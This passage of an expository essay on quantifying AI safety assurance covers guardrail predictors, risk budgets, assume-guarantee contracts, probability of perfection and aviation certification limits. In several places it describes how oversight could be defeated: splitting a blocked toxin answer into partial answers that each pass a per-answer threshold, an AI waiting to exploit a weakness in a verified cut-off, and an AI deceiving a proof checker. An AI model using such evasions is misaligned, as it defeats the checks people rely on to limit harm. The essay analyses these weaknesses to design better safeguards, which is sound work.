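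Scientist AI is also meant to give reasons that people can inspect. Suppose it puts the chance of an overflow tonight at 1 in a million, because a surge happens on one night in 1,000 and the overflow pipe is blocked on one night in 1,000. An engineer can check the pipe and the pressure records. It takes only about 3,000 trials to support each figure, although the engineer would also have to find out whether surges tend to wash debris into the pipe. If the harm is a worsening depression, a psychiatrist can't check the probability alone but can judge whether the reasons make sense.

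A predictor can give good reasons for a bad estimate, because the network may have reached the estimate in some other way. Auditors can partly test for this. If they tell the predictor that the pipe is blocked, its estimate should rise to about 1 in 1,000. If the estimate barely changes, it didn't depend on the stated reason. It is harder to notice a missing reason, such as a neighbour's hose in the tank.

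### What an auditor has to trust

| | Proof certificate | Predictor's estimate | Cryptographic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check | Every step from the assumptions to the conclusion | Calibration, scores and consistency on the available questions | That a stated condition holds or a stated program ran |
| People have to judge | The specification and the world model | The reasons, and whether the test questions resemble real use | The policy and the source of the data |
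| The auditor has to trust | The checker and the logic | That the predictor is as good on rare dangers as on the test questions | The translation into algebra and the cryptography |

Auditors of a predictor also depend more on the developer. They need to know what was in the training data, or they can't tell which questions were held out. They have to ask the predictor a great many questions and start again after each retraining, because a record of three million harmless trials is evidence only about the version that produced it. A developer that releases a new version every few months would never complete a six-year test. If the supplier of the tank's AI changes the controller, it has to send a new proof, but the water company can check the proof in moments and keep the same world model until something about the tank changes.

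## How do assurances combine over many actions and components?

An auditor who has checked the risk of one action doesn't know the risk of running the system for a year. An AI that controls a water tank sends thousands of commands a year. It also depends on pumps, sensors and other software, each of which may have its own assurance.

### Small risks over many actions

In the exploding-bandit experiment, even the guardrail that used the true probability of harm allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of death over a 25-step episode is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. The guardrail worked as designed, but its threshold limited the risk of each action rather than the total risk over the episode.

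The simplest way to bound the total is to add up the risks:

P(at least one harm in n actions) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This sum bound holds however the actions are related. Suppose the tank's controller sends 20 closing commands a day, and each fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Over a year's 7,300 commands, the risk of at least one failure is at most 73%. The tank proof used a slightly stronger assumption, that the 1 in 10,000 limit holds whatever happened before. Under that assumption, the risk is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 52%. To guarantee a yearly risk of at most 1% with the sum bound, each command's failure probability must be at most 1 in 730,000.

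A proof that harm is impossible in the world model avoids this problem, because probabilities of zero still add up to zero. A supermartingale certificate also avoids it, by covering the whole run at once. In the example of draining a leaking tank, the 1 in 1,024 limit applied to the entire job, however long it took. A verifier that can certify a whole run should therefore do so instead of certifying each step and adding up the results.

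Doubts about the world model still accumulate. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance ε of being wrong each minute, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where n is the number of minutes, gives a 59% chance that it stays right for a year of the tank's operation. The formula requires ε to limit the chance of a new error given that the model has been right so far. If ε only limits the chance of an error in each minute taken separately, the guaranteed figure is 1 − nε, or 47%. The real figure could be much higher. If the model is either right all year or wrong from the first minute, the risk for the whole year is one in a million. The same ε per minute is therefore compatible with any figure from 47% to 99.9999%, and narrowing that range requires knowing how errors in different minutes are related.

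### Contracts between components

Verifying a large system in one piece quickly becomes impossible. According to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), the size of a system is the product of the sizes of its components. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ states together. Engineers therefore try to verify each component separately and combine the results.

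The usual tool is an assume-guarantee contract. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it as a pair (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its inputs and G is what it guarantees about its outputs whenever A holds. A pressure regulator on the tank's supply pipe might guarantee an inflow of at most 10 litres a minute, assuming that the mains pressure stays below some limit. The valve controller guarantees a level of at most 950 litres, assuming an inflow of at most 10 litres a minute. Because the regulator guarantees the inflow limit that the controller assumes, the two proofs together show that the level stays at or below 950 litres as long as the mains pressure stays below its limit. If the water company replaces the regulator, it needs a new proof only for the regulator.

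Combining guarantees is harder when each component relies on the other. Suppose the regulator can keep the inflow to 10 litres a minute only if the valve doesn't open and close in quick succession, which would send pressure waves through the pipe. The controller switches the valve slowly unless the inflow exceeds that limit, when an emergency routine starts switching it rapidly. Each guarantee then holds if the other one does. But if the valve switches rapidly and the inflow exceeds the limit from the start, both guarantees fail without either component violating its contract, because both assumptions are false. *A Logical View of Composition* states the circular rule for two components, which concludes that both guarantees hold because each holds if the other does, and notes that it is not valid in general.

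The contracts must require each component's guarantee to stay true for at least one step longer than its assumption, as Abadi and Lamport do in *Conjoining Specifications*. If a contract only required the guarantee to hold when the assumption holds over the system's whole history, a component could break its guarantee first and be excused if the assumption failed later. For example, a controller that overfilled the tank on Monday would satisfy its contract if the regulator failed on Tuesday.

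With this condition, the circular reasoning is sound. Neither assumption has been broken before the first minute, so both guarantees hold during it. Both assumptions have then held up to the second minute, so both guarantees hold during that minute too, and so on. This is the same kind of argument as an inductive invariant. It works for safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite time, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If each of two pumps is required to start eventually only if the other does, both can stay off forever without violating their contracts.

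### Components without a specification

If the tank's gauge is replaced with a camera and a neural network that reads the water level from the picture, the controller's proof needs an assumption such as "the reading is within 5 litres of the true level". The network can't guarantee this for every picture, since some show only fog or a spider on the lens. The guarantee would have to be limited to pictures that are clear enough, but nobody has a formal definition of those, and a contract can't supply one. Without that definition, nobody can prove a guarantee for the network, so the assumption in the controller's proof remains unproven.

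Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a need for compositional verification without compositional specifications. They point out that safety may be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision between cars even if they can't define correct object detection. They also cite methods that automatically divide a system into components and infer contracts between them. Such a contract could specify how accurate the camera has to be for the tank to be safe, but someone would still have to show that the camera is that accurate.

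One way around the problem is to rely on the learned component as little as possible. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to AI agents. Two parties sign a contract, and each of the agent's tool calls (requests to run a program or use a service) must come with a proof that the contract holds throughout the operation. If the proof fails, the call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message it can use to try again. The guarantees hold for every agent because they depend on assumptions about things such as the models of the tools, rather than the agent. This wouldn't help with the camera, because the controller needs the camera's output to be true, not merely permitted.

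A weaker method, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), also checks only the agent's calls. It turns rules about sequences of tool calls into small programs that always give the same verdict on the same sequence. These rules can catch combinations that rules about single calls miss, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing a stranger. Extending the contracts to several agents working together is future work.

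The other option is to measure how often a component keeps its contract. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for systems with learned components, defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the probability that a run of the system satisfies "if A, then G". A run in which the assumption A fails therefore counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose the camera's contract assumes daylight and half the runs take place at night. The contract could hold with a probability of 99% even if the camera's reading was wrong in 51% of the runs.

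*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes chaining contracts of this kind for AI agents. Its example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules, the second checks that the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and the third controls its movements. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three do is at least p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. For example, if each probability is 99%, the combined probability is at least 97%.

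That is the sum bound again, and the hard part is getting the three numbers. Each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, so standard statistical formulas for independent trials don't apply. Someone also has to measure everything again after an update to the underlying language model. Bensalem and colleagues object that in an ordinary contract even a slight violation of the assumption cancels the whole guarantee. They would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation, but this requires a way to measure how far one behaviour is from another, and nobody has a suitable measure for the plans of language models.

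### Failures with a common cause

So far, exactly how the risks are related has affected only how tight a bound is. For a Bayesian predictor, it can greatly change the combined risk, because uncertainty about which theory is true affects every action at once.

Suppose a theory has a 1% chance of being true. If it is true, each of an AI's actions has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others; otherwise, none fail. The risk of one action failing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Someone who treated these risks as independent would calculate the risk of at least one failure in 1,000 actions as 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The correct figure is 0.01 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), or almost exactly 1%, because no action can fail unless the theory is true.

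When failures share a cause, treating them as independent overstates the risk if any one failure is enough to cause harm, but understates it if harm requires several failures together. Suppose two guardrails check an action, and harm occurs only if both fail. Each fails with a probability of 1% if a particular theory is true, and never otherwise. If the theory has a 1% probability of being true, each guardrail has a 1 in 10,000 probability of failing, and multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁸. The correct probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, even if the guardrails have nothing in common except their dependence on that theory.

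| | Independent failures | Shared theory | Highest possible for any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1,000 actions fails | 9.5% | 1% | 10% |
| Both guardrails fail on one action | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |

In the worst case, the two guardrails always fail together, so the second one adds nothing. This can easily happen in practice. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that removes private data from files. If the tool fails with probability p and someone runs it twice on the same file, the risk is still p, rather than the p² that would follow if the runs were independent, because the second run will miss whatever the first one missed.

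Bensalem and colleagues note that if one language model underlies several layers, the layers may all fail at once, and that calculations that assume independence are then too pessimistic. That is right for their robot, which needs every layer to work, but the same calculations are too optimistic for a stack of redundant guardrails, where any one of them could prevent the harm.

Although the shared theory gives only a 1% chance of any failure in a thousand actions, the expected number of failures is 0.1 in both calculations, because with the shared theory the failures occur together. If a thousand towns each use the same guardrail for one action, there is a 99% chance of no accidents and a 1% chance of about ten. A single operator who takes the actions one after another and stops at the first failure is better off. After 500 actions without a failure, the theory has become very implausible,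 and the risk of the next action has fallen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.5 million.

A predictor can get these figures right if it calculates the risk of the whole plan under each theory and then averages over the theories. Averaging for each action first and then combining the results loses the information that the actions share a cause. The cautious bound requires the same order of calculation. If the theory counts as plausible, the bound is 1% for one action and more than 99.99% for a thousand, so a guardrail that applied the bound to the whole plan would refuse it.

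When nobody knows how the risks are related, it is safest to assume the worst correlation. Solko-Breslin and colleagues do this for AI agents that handle confidential files. In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and sends the result to an outside company. There is a 90% chance that the first file is sensitive, a 10% chance that the redaction fails and a 20% chance that the second file is sensitive. The chance of a leak is 27.2% if these events are independent and 30% under the worst correlation. A monitor that blocks risks of 30% or more would therefore allow the transfer if it assumed independence, but block it if it assumed the worst correlation.

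Finding the exact worst case takes too long for a monitor that must decide before each action, because the number of combinations doubles with every added fact. The researchers instead track only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the resulting figure is never below the worst case, but it may be higher, which can lead the monitor to block harmless actions. The method still requires correct failure rates for the tools and assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often.

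### Confidence is spent once, risk at every step

The posterior bound on harm involves two small probabilities that are easy to confuse. The chance that the true theory ever drops out of the plausible set is δ, and the highest risk the guardrail allows for a single action is C.

In the theorem of Bengio and colleagues, δ covers all times and all actions together, so a guardrail that runs for ten years uses up no more δ than one that runs for a day. The threshold gives no such protection, since every action may carry a risk of up to C. With an exact posterior and the true theory on the list, the total for n actions is therefore

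P(at least one harm) ≤ δ + n × C

With δ at 1% and C at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 11% for 1,000 actions and 21% for 2,000. Reducing δ to zero would lower each limit by only one percentage point. To lower the limit for 1,000 actions to 2%, the developer has to cut C to 1 in 100,000, and the guardrail will then block useful actions more often.

However, δ covers only one predictor and one stream of data. If a hundred towns each train a predictor on their own records, the chance that at least one loses the true theory can be as high as 100 × δ.

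### A limit per answer and a limit for the deployment

The n × C formula works when a single action directly causes each harm, as when a command to open the valve causes an overflow. Many harms that concern LawZero build up over several answers, none of which causes the harm alone. Its 2026 design therefore sets two limits on the increase in the log-odds of harm, α for each answer and A_safe for the whole deployment.

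As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the first limit does not imply the second. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.01, and the increases add, the total increase is 10. This multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. With α = 0.5, each of these answers would still be far below the guardrail's limit.

A user could exploit this. In LawZero's toxin example, the guardrail blocked the full answer, which raised the log-odds by about 3.7. The same information would get through if it were split into eight partial answers that each add 0.46.

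The increases also may not add up to the total. Ten answers that repeat the same fact may do little more harm than one, while two halves of a recipe may be harmless separately and dangerous together. For a fixed list of questions, the increases would add up exactly if the predictor assessed each answer with all the earlier ones released and all the later ones withheld. The guardrail's rule instead changes the treatment of one question and leaves the rule for all the others unchanged. There is also no fixed list, because users choose their next question after seeing the last answer.

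The predictor can at least take earlier questions into account, since the guardrail's definition allows the context to include them but does not require it. With this history, the predictor can recognise the second half of the recipe. If two users ask for one half each, it needs the history of both conversations.

### Risk budgets

As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest treating A_safe as a budget. For a deployment of limited length, the developer can divide the budget equally among the answers in advance. With A_safe = 1 and 1,000 answers, each answer may add at most 0.001. This is simple but wasteful, because most answers add nothing and leave their share unused, while an important answer that adds 0.2 is blocked.

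An online budget starts at 1, and the system subtracts the estimated increase in risk each time it releases an answer. It can release an answer that adds 0.2 as long as at least 0.2 is left. When the budget reaches 0, the system withholds every answer that would add risk. The total is meaningful only if the developer has first established how the separate increases combine, which Bengio and colleagues leave to the designers of each deployment.

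For harms that follow directly from one action, a budget in plain probabilities is easier to justify. If the guardrail assigns each action at least its true risk, given everything that has happened so far, and never lets the total exceed 1%, the chance of any harm is at most 1%. This holds even if a hostile AI chooses the actions, because the bound doesn't depend on how the actions are related. However, the AI can still look for actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. If the predictor underestimates risks by a factor of ten, a budget of 1% only limits the chance of harm to 10%.

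Solko-Breslin and colleagues recalculate the risk of the agent's whole run before each new action, rather than counting each action's risk separately. In one of their examples, a monitor must decide whether to let an agent send data to an outside service. The agent shouldn't send it if either of two earlier messages contained company secrets, and the chances of that are 45% for one message and 25% for the other. A monitor with a limit of 50% for each message would clear both, but the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if they are independent and could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

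If a water tank's controller uses up its risk budget by June, the tank can't stop operating for the rest of the year, so the operator will want to renew the budget. Bengio and colleagues list resets after each episode among the options for future work. But a reset limits only the risk of one period. With a fresh budget of 1 in 10,000 every morning, the limit for a year is about 3.6%, and for ten years it is more than 30%. To keep the total fixed for an unlimited time, the renewals have to shrink, for example by half each year, until the system can hardly do anything that carries a risk.

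## How much confidence does a proof deserve, stated as a probability?

A limit on risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so anyone who relies on a proof should also count the risk that the argument is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the total as a sum:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

A proof supplies only P(harm | sound), the probability of harm if the proof and its assumptions are sound. Suppose a verifier proves that the water tank has at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of overflowing in the coming year, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the world model is wrong. If a wrong model made an overflow certain, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000, a million times the proved figure. If a wrong model made the chance of an overflow only 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about one in a million. In both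 cases, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Tightening the proved bound to 10⁻¹² would barely reduce the total risk, but halving the chance of a wrong model would roughly halve it.

Ord and his co-authors argue that when an argument gives an extremely low probability, doubt about the argument raises the estimated risk, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that, in general, doubt could just as well lower the estimate.

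As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol and colleagues that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. A proof checker catches mistakes of that kind, so these rates probably overstate the chance of an error in the steps of a machine-checked proof. But Ord and colleagues distinguish calculation errors from errors in the theory or the model, which a checker does not catch.

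The same sum applies to a Bayesian predictor. Its posterior average already accounts for uncertainty about which theory on its list is true, but not for the chance that the list is inadequate or that the neural network has approximated the posterior badly.

No argument can remove all doubt about its own correctness. A second, independent argument still helps, because the conclusion then loses its support only if both are flawed.

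### Probability of perfection

Around 2000, Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist at City University in London, proposed expressing confidence in a program as a probability of perfection, the degree of belief that it has no fault that could ever cause a failure. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains that perfection is stronger than correctness, because a program that correctly implements a bad specification is still imperfect. He suggests imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same job using the same methods. The probability of perfection is the share of those programs that would never fail.

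A demand is an occasion on which a protection system has to act. Only an imperfect system can fail, so the probability that it fails on a demand is at most the probability that it is imperfect.

The probability that a system is imperfect doesn't grow with use, whereas a small risk per action adds up. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 independent demands. To be 90% sure that it never fails, an assessor could show that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands, or justify a 90% probability of perfection. If the same system had to face a million demands, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would make at least one failure almost certain, but a 90% probability of perfection would still give a 90% chance of no failures.

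### One tested channel and one possibly perfect channel

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to believe it has no faults. The secondary system is much simpler and uses no software. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what an assessor can claim about the reliability of such a pair.

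Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels usually understates the risk that both fail, because some demands are hard for both. Multiplication understated the risk for two guardrails in the same way, because they also had a shared cause of failure.

The argument is different if channel A has a tested failure rate and channel B may be perfect:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
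2. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect.
3. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, and tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

Therefore, if pA is the probability that A fails on a demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect,

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB.

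This suggests a way to combine the two kinds of assurance. For the tank, channel A could be the AI controller with a predictor as its guardrail, and channel B could be a small, formally verified cut-off that shuts the valve when the tank is nearly full. No one could plausibly claim that a neural network is perfect, but engineers can measure how often it fails. If tests show that A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the cut-off has a 1% probability of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

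However, step 4 assumes that channel A doesn't look for faults in channel B. A capable AI might behave well until it finds a weakness in the cut-off, and only then send a dangerous command. Its failures would then depend on B's imperfection, so multiplying the probabilities would no longer be valid. The assessor could claim only that the system's failure probability is at most pB, or 1%.

### Doubts that affect both channels

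Nobody knows pA or pB exactly, so the bound becomes the average of their product over the assessor's beliefs. The assessor's beliefs about pA and pB may be correlated. If A fails in testing, an assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the system's purpose, which would make B suspect as well. The average of the product is then higher than the product of the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only good reason for such a correlation is a possible cause common to both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. They set aside a probability C for common causes and assume that if one exists, both channels certainly fail. If PA and PB are the assessor's average values for pA and pB when there is no common cause, the bound becomes

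C + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², so the total, C + PA × PB, is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because C is unchanged. The cut-off needs its own sensor, because if it reads the same gauge as the AI and that gauge sticks on 1 demand in 1,000, C is at least 10⁻³ and the cut-off adds almost no protection.

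Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", requires no assumption about correlation. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. But the remaining doubt matters much more than the 10⁻⁸, because the assessor's two claims are compatible with an average failure probability of about 5% if both channels are bad in the same circumstances.

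Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to a monitor that watches a complex system and raises an alarm. In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their cockpit displays went blank. A monitor had triggered a reset because its designers required it to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

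They conclude that "perfection" is the wrong concept for the link between a monitored property and the event it is meant to detect, because the link may be good in some situations and bad in others. Assessors have to measure its reliability instead. For guaranteed-safe AI, a probability of perfection is therefore easier to justify for a small cut-off than for a world model of a town.

### Using the worst prior

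Testing can show that a system is unlikely to fail even if its proof is flawed. To combine the tests with the proof, an assessor needs a prior over possible failure probabilities, but few experts can honestly provide a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and uses the worst prior consistent with them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start with the belief, held with confidence 1 − x, that the failure probability is at most y. In the worst case, the failure probability is exactly y if the belief is right and 1 if it is wrong, so the average is x + y − xy, which is never lower than the doubt x. During the assessment of Sizewell B, some people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, they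 could safely claim 10⁻³. To justify that claim by this formula, they would have needed to be 99.91% confident of 10⁻⁴.

Failure-free testing quickly lowers the worst-case average failure probability. With 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, this average is about 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. It can never fall below 0.0005, however long testing continues, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to lower values.

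A belief in perfection removes this floor. Suppose the assessor gives perfection a probability of θ and says nothing about how often an imperfect system would fail. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure probability q. A perfect system always survives n independent demands, and an imperfect one survives them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the average failure probability after n demands without a failure is

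(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)ⁿ).

The worst q lies between two extremes. If q is tiny, the system will hardly ever fail, and if q is large, it would probably have failed already. For θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the worst q is about 0.00104, and a system with that q has a 35% chance of surviving all the tests. The average is

0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.354 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.354) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 25,000.

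The same calculation gives these worst-case averages:

| Belief in perfection (θ) | After 100 demands | After 1,000 demands | After 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No useful bound | No useful bound | No useful bound |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.99 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

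If θ = 0, the prior can put all its probability on one value of q, such as 0.5. A system with q = 0.5 would almost never survive 1,000 demands, but Bayes' rule can't assign probability to values that the prior has ruled out.

For larger θ, the worst case is always below (1 − θ) / (2.718 × θ × n). Running ten times as many tests therefore lowers this bound about as much as cutting the doubt, 1 − θ, to a tenth. Without tests, a 10% chance of a flawed proof would leave a risk of up to 10%. The 1,000 tests reduce that risk so much because they show that even a flawed system probably doesn't fail often.

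Priors that look pessimistic can produce optimistic estimates. Suppose an assessor with θ = 0.9 assumes that an imperfect system is equally likely to have any failure probability from 0 to 1. An imperfect system would then fail half the time on average. But most such systems would fail almost at once, so after 1,000 successful demands the assessor's expected probability of failure is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times lower than the worst case.

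The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the probability of surviving a series of future demands, with or without past failures. With an original belief in perfection of θ = 0.9 and 1,000 successful demands, the worst-case chance of surviving the next 1,000 is about 97.4%. As the number of future demands grows, this chance falls towards 90%, the value of θ, but never below it.

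A single failure proves that the system is imperfect, and the worst case then becomes very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this sensible, because when a supposedly faultless product fails, people normally withdraw it and look for the cause.

### Where could the belief in perfection come from?

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, derives a probability of perfection from the operating experience of similar earlier systems. But years without a failure don't prove that an earlier system was perfect. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest treating such systems as having a failure probability close to zero, which can still support useful predictions. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel result to channels that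 are "quasi-perfect" in this way.

A probability can also be estimated from the share of faults that a verification method misses. If programs of a certain kind have five faults on average, and verification catches 99% of them, an average of 0.05 faults remain. The probability that any fault remains is then at most 5%.

A proof raises the probability that a program is perfect because an imperfect program is less likely to have one. Suppose an assessor gives a program even odds of being perfect and expects the verifier to find a proof if it is. If 1 in 20 imperfect programs would also get a proof, because their faults lie outside what the proof covers, then a proof raises the odds to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. A better proof checker would hardly change this figure, but a specification or world model that missed fewer faults would raise it.

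Rushby has done many formal verifications, and from that experience he worries most that the formal statements don't mean what their author intended, then that the analysis leaves something out, and least about a fault in the proving software. For small, simple programs, he thinks an assessor could justify probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ for these three flaws, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴ together. He leaves wrong safety requirements out of this total because they would undermine the safety case for the whole system.

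These figures look optimistic for anything larger. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified distributed systems they examined. Rushby knew of no false theorem that had "escaped" from a major verification system into wider use, but the people who wrote those proofs weren't trying to deceive the checker. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might try to deceive it, and the faults found in Lean in 2026 suggest that 10⁻⁵ would then need separate justification. Littlewood and Rushby later gave a range of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ for the probability of imperfection and deliberately used 10⁻² in their example.

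Proofs that take little effort to produce may eventually provide better data. If years of use and attack reveal no violation of the 239 properties that Claude proved for open-source libraries, the 3/n rule would suggest that fewer than about 1.3% of such proofs are misleading. But all 239 rely on the same model of a processor, so they are not independent, and the figure would apply only to similar proofs about software.

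### Are these numbers invented?

Many safety engineers distrust numbers of this kind. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, and knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

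Strigini and Povyakalo accept part of this. They note that people become good at estimating probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, whereas an expert in critical software sees few products and may never learn whether any of them was perfect. They argue that this is a reason to ask the expert for as little as possible, namely one number instead of a whole distribution, and to assume the worst case for everything else. They also point out that the usual alternative is no more scientific, because many standards prescribe development methods for a required failure rate although nobody has shown that those methods achieve it.

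Ord and colleagues add that even crude estimates can change a decision. Someone who thinks a model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that a wrong model would probably lead to harm, shouldn't rely on a bound of 10⁻⁹. This holds whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

The guess matters most when it is very close to 1. After 1,000 successful demands, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the worst case about seven times higher, which many decisions could tolerate. But an assessor allowed to choose θ = 0.999999 can get almost any answer without running more tests. A belief of 50% or 90% backed by extensive testing therefore deserves more trust than a belief very close to 1 with little testing, even if both give the same final figure.

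For large arguments, the numbers may be useful only for comparison. The 2025 work on frontier AI applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI system can't help with serious cyberattacks. The method's developers, Bloomfield and Rushby, warn that its absolute confidence values mean little, partly because small doubts add up. If an argument needs 100 claims to be true and each has a 1% chance of being false, the guaranteed confidence in the conclusion is zero. Comparing the values can still show which version of an argument is stronger and where more evidence would help most.

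### Applications to machine learning

Researchers have applied conservative Bayesian inference mainly to self-driving cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adds prior evidence to road tests, which alone would take an infeasible number of miles. This can help substantially if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before it reaches the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorems and adds conditions for applying them to self-driving cars.

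Road tests are rarely independent, because conditions at one moment resemble those a second later. If 1,000 demands were ten groups of 100 nearly identical ones, they would count as only about ten independent demands. For θ = 0.9, the worst case would then rise from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to about 3.7 × 10⁻³. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) therefore includes doubt about independence in the inference.

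Missing details can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks the plans of a machine-learning driving system and decides whether to intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by braking for no reason. In their example, a detailed log of 50,000 decisions shows two errors of each kind, while a coarser log might record only the total of four. They show that even an assessor who tries to use the coarser log cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

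They also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing self-driving cars in stages. The developer starts with limited use, and each period without a failure provides evidence for wider use. Starting small keeps the risk low while confidence is low. This approach suits cars because society can survive a failure in a small early fleet, but it may not survive a failure in the most dangerous uses of AI.

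## What have safety regulators accepted in aviation, nuclear power and rail?

For decades, regulators of aircraft, reactors and trains have had to decide how far to trust failure probabilities and proofs. They have accepted both, but usually for different parts of a system and together with other evidence.

### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft type as a whole, including its software. The manufacturer has to work out how the aircraft's systems could fail and show that the worst failures are the rarest. These limits come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

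| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A few people seriously injured or killed | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

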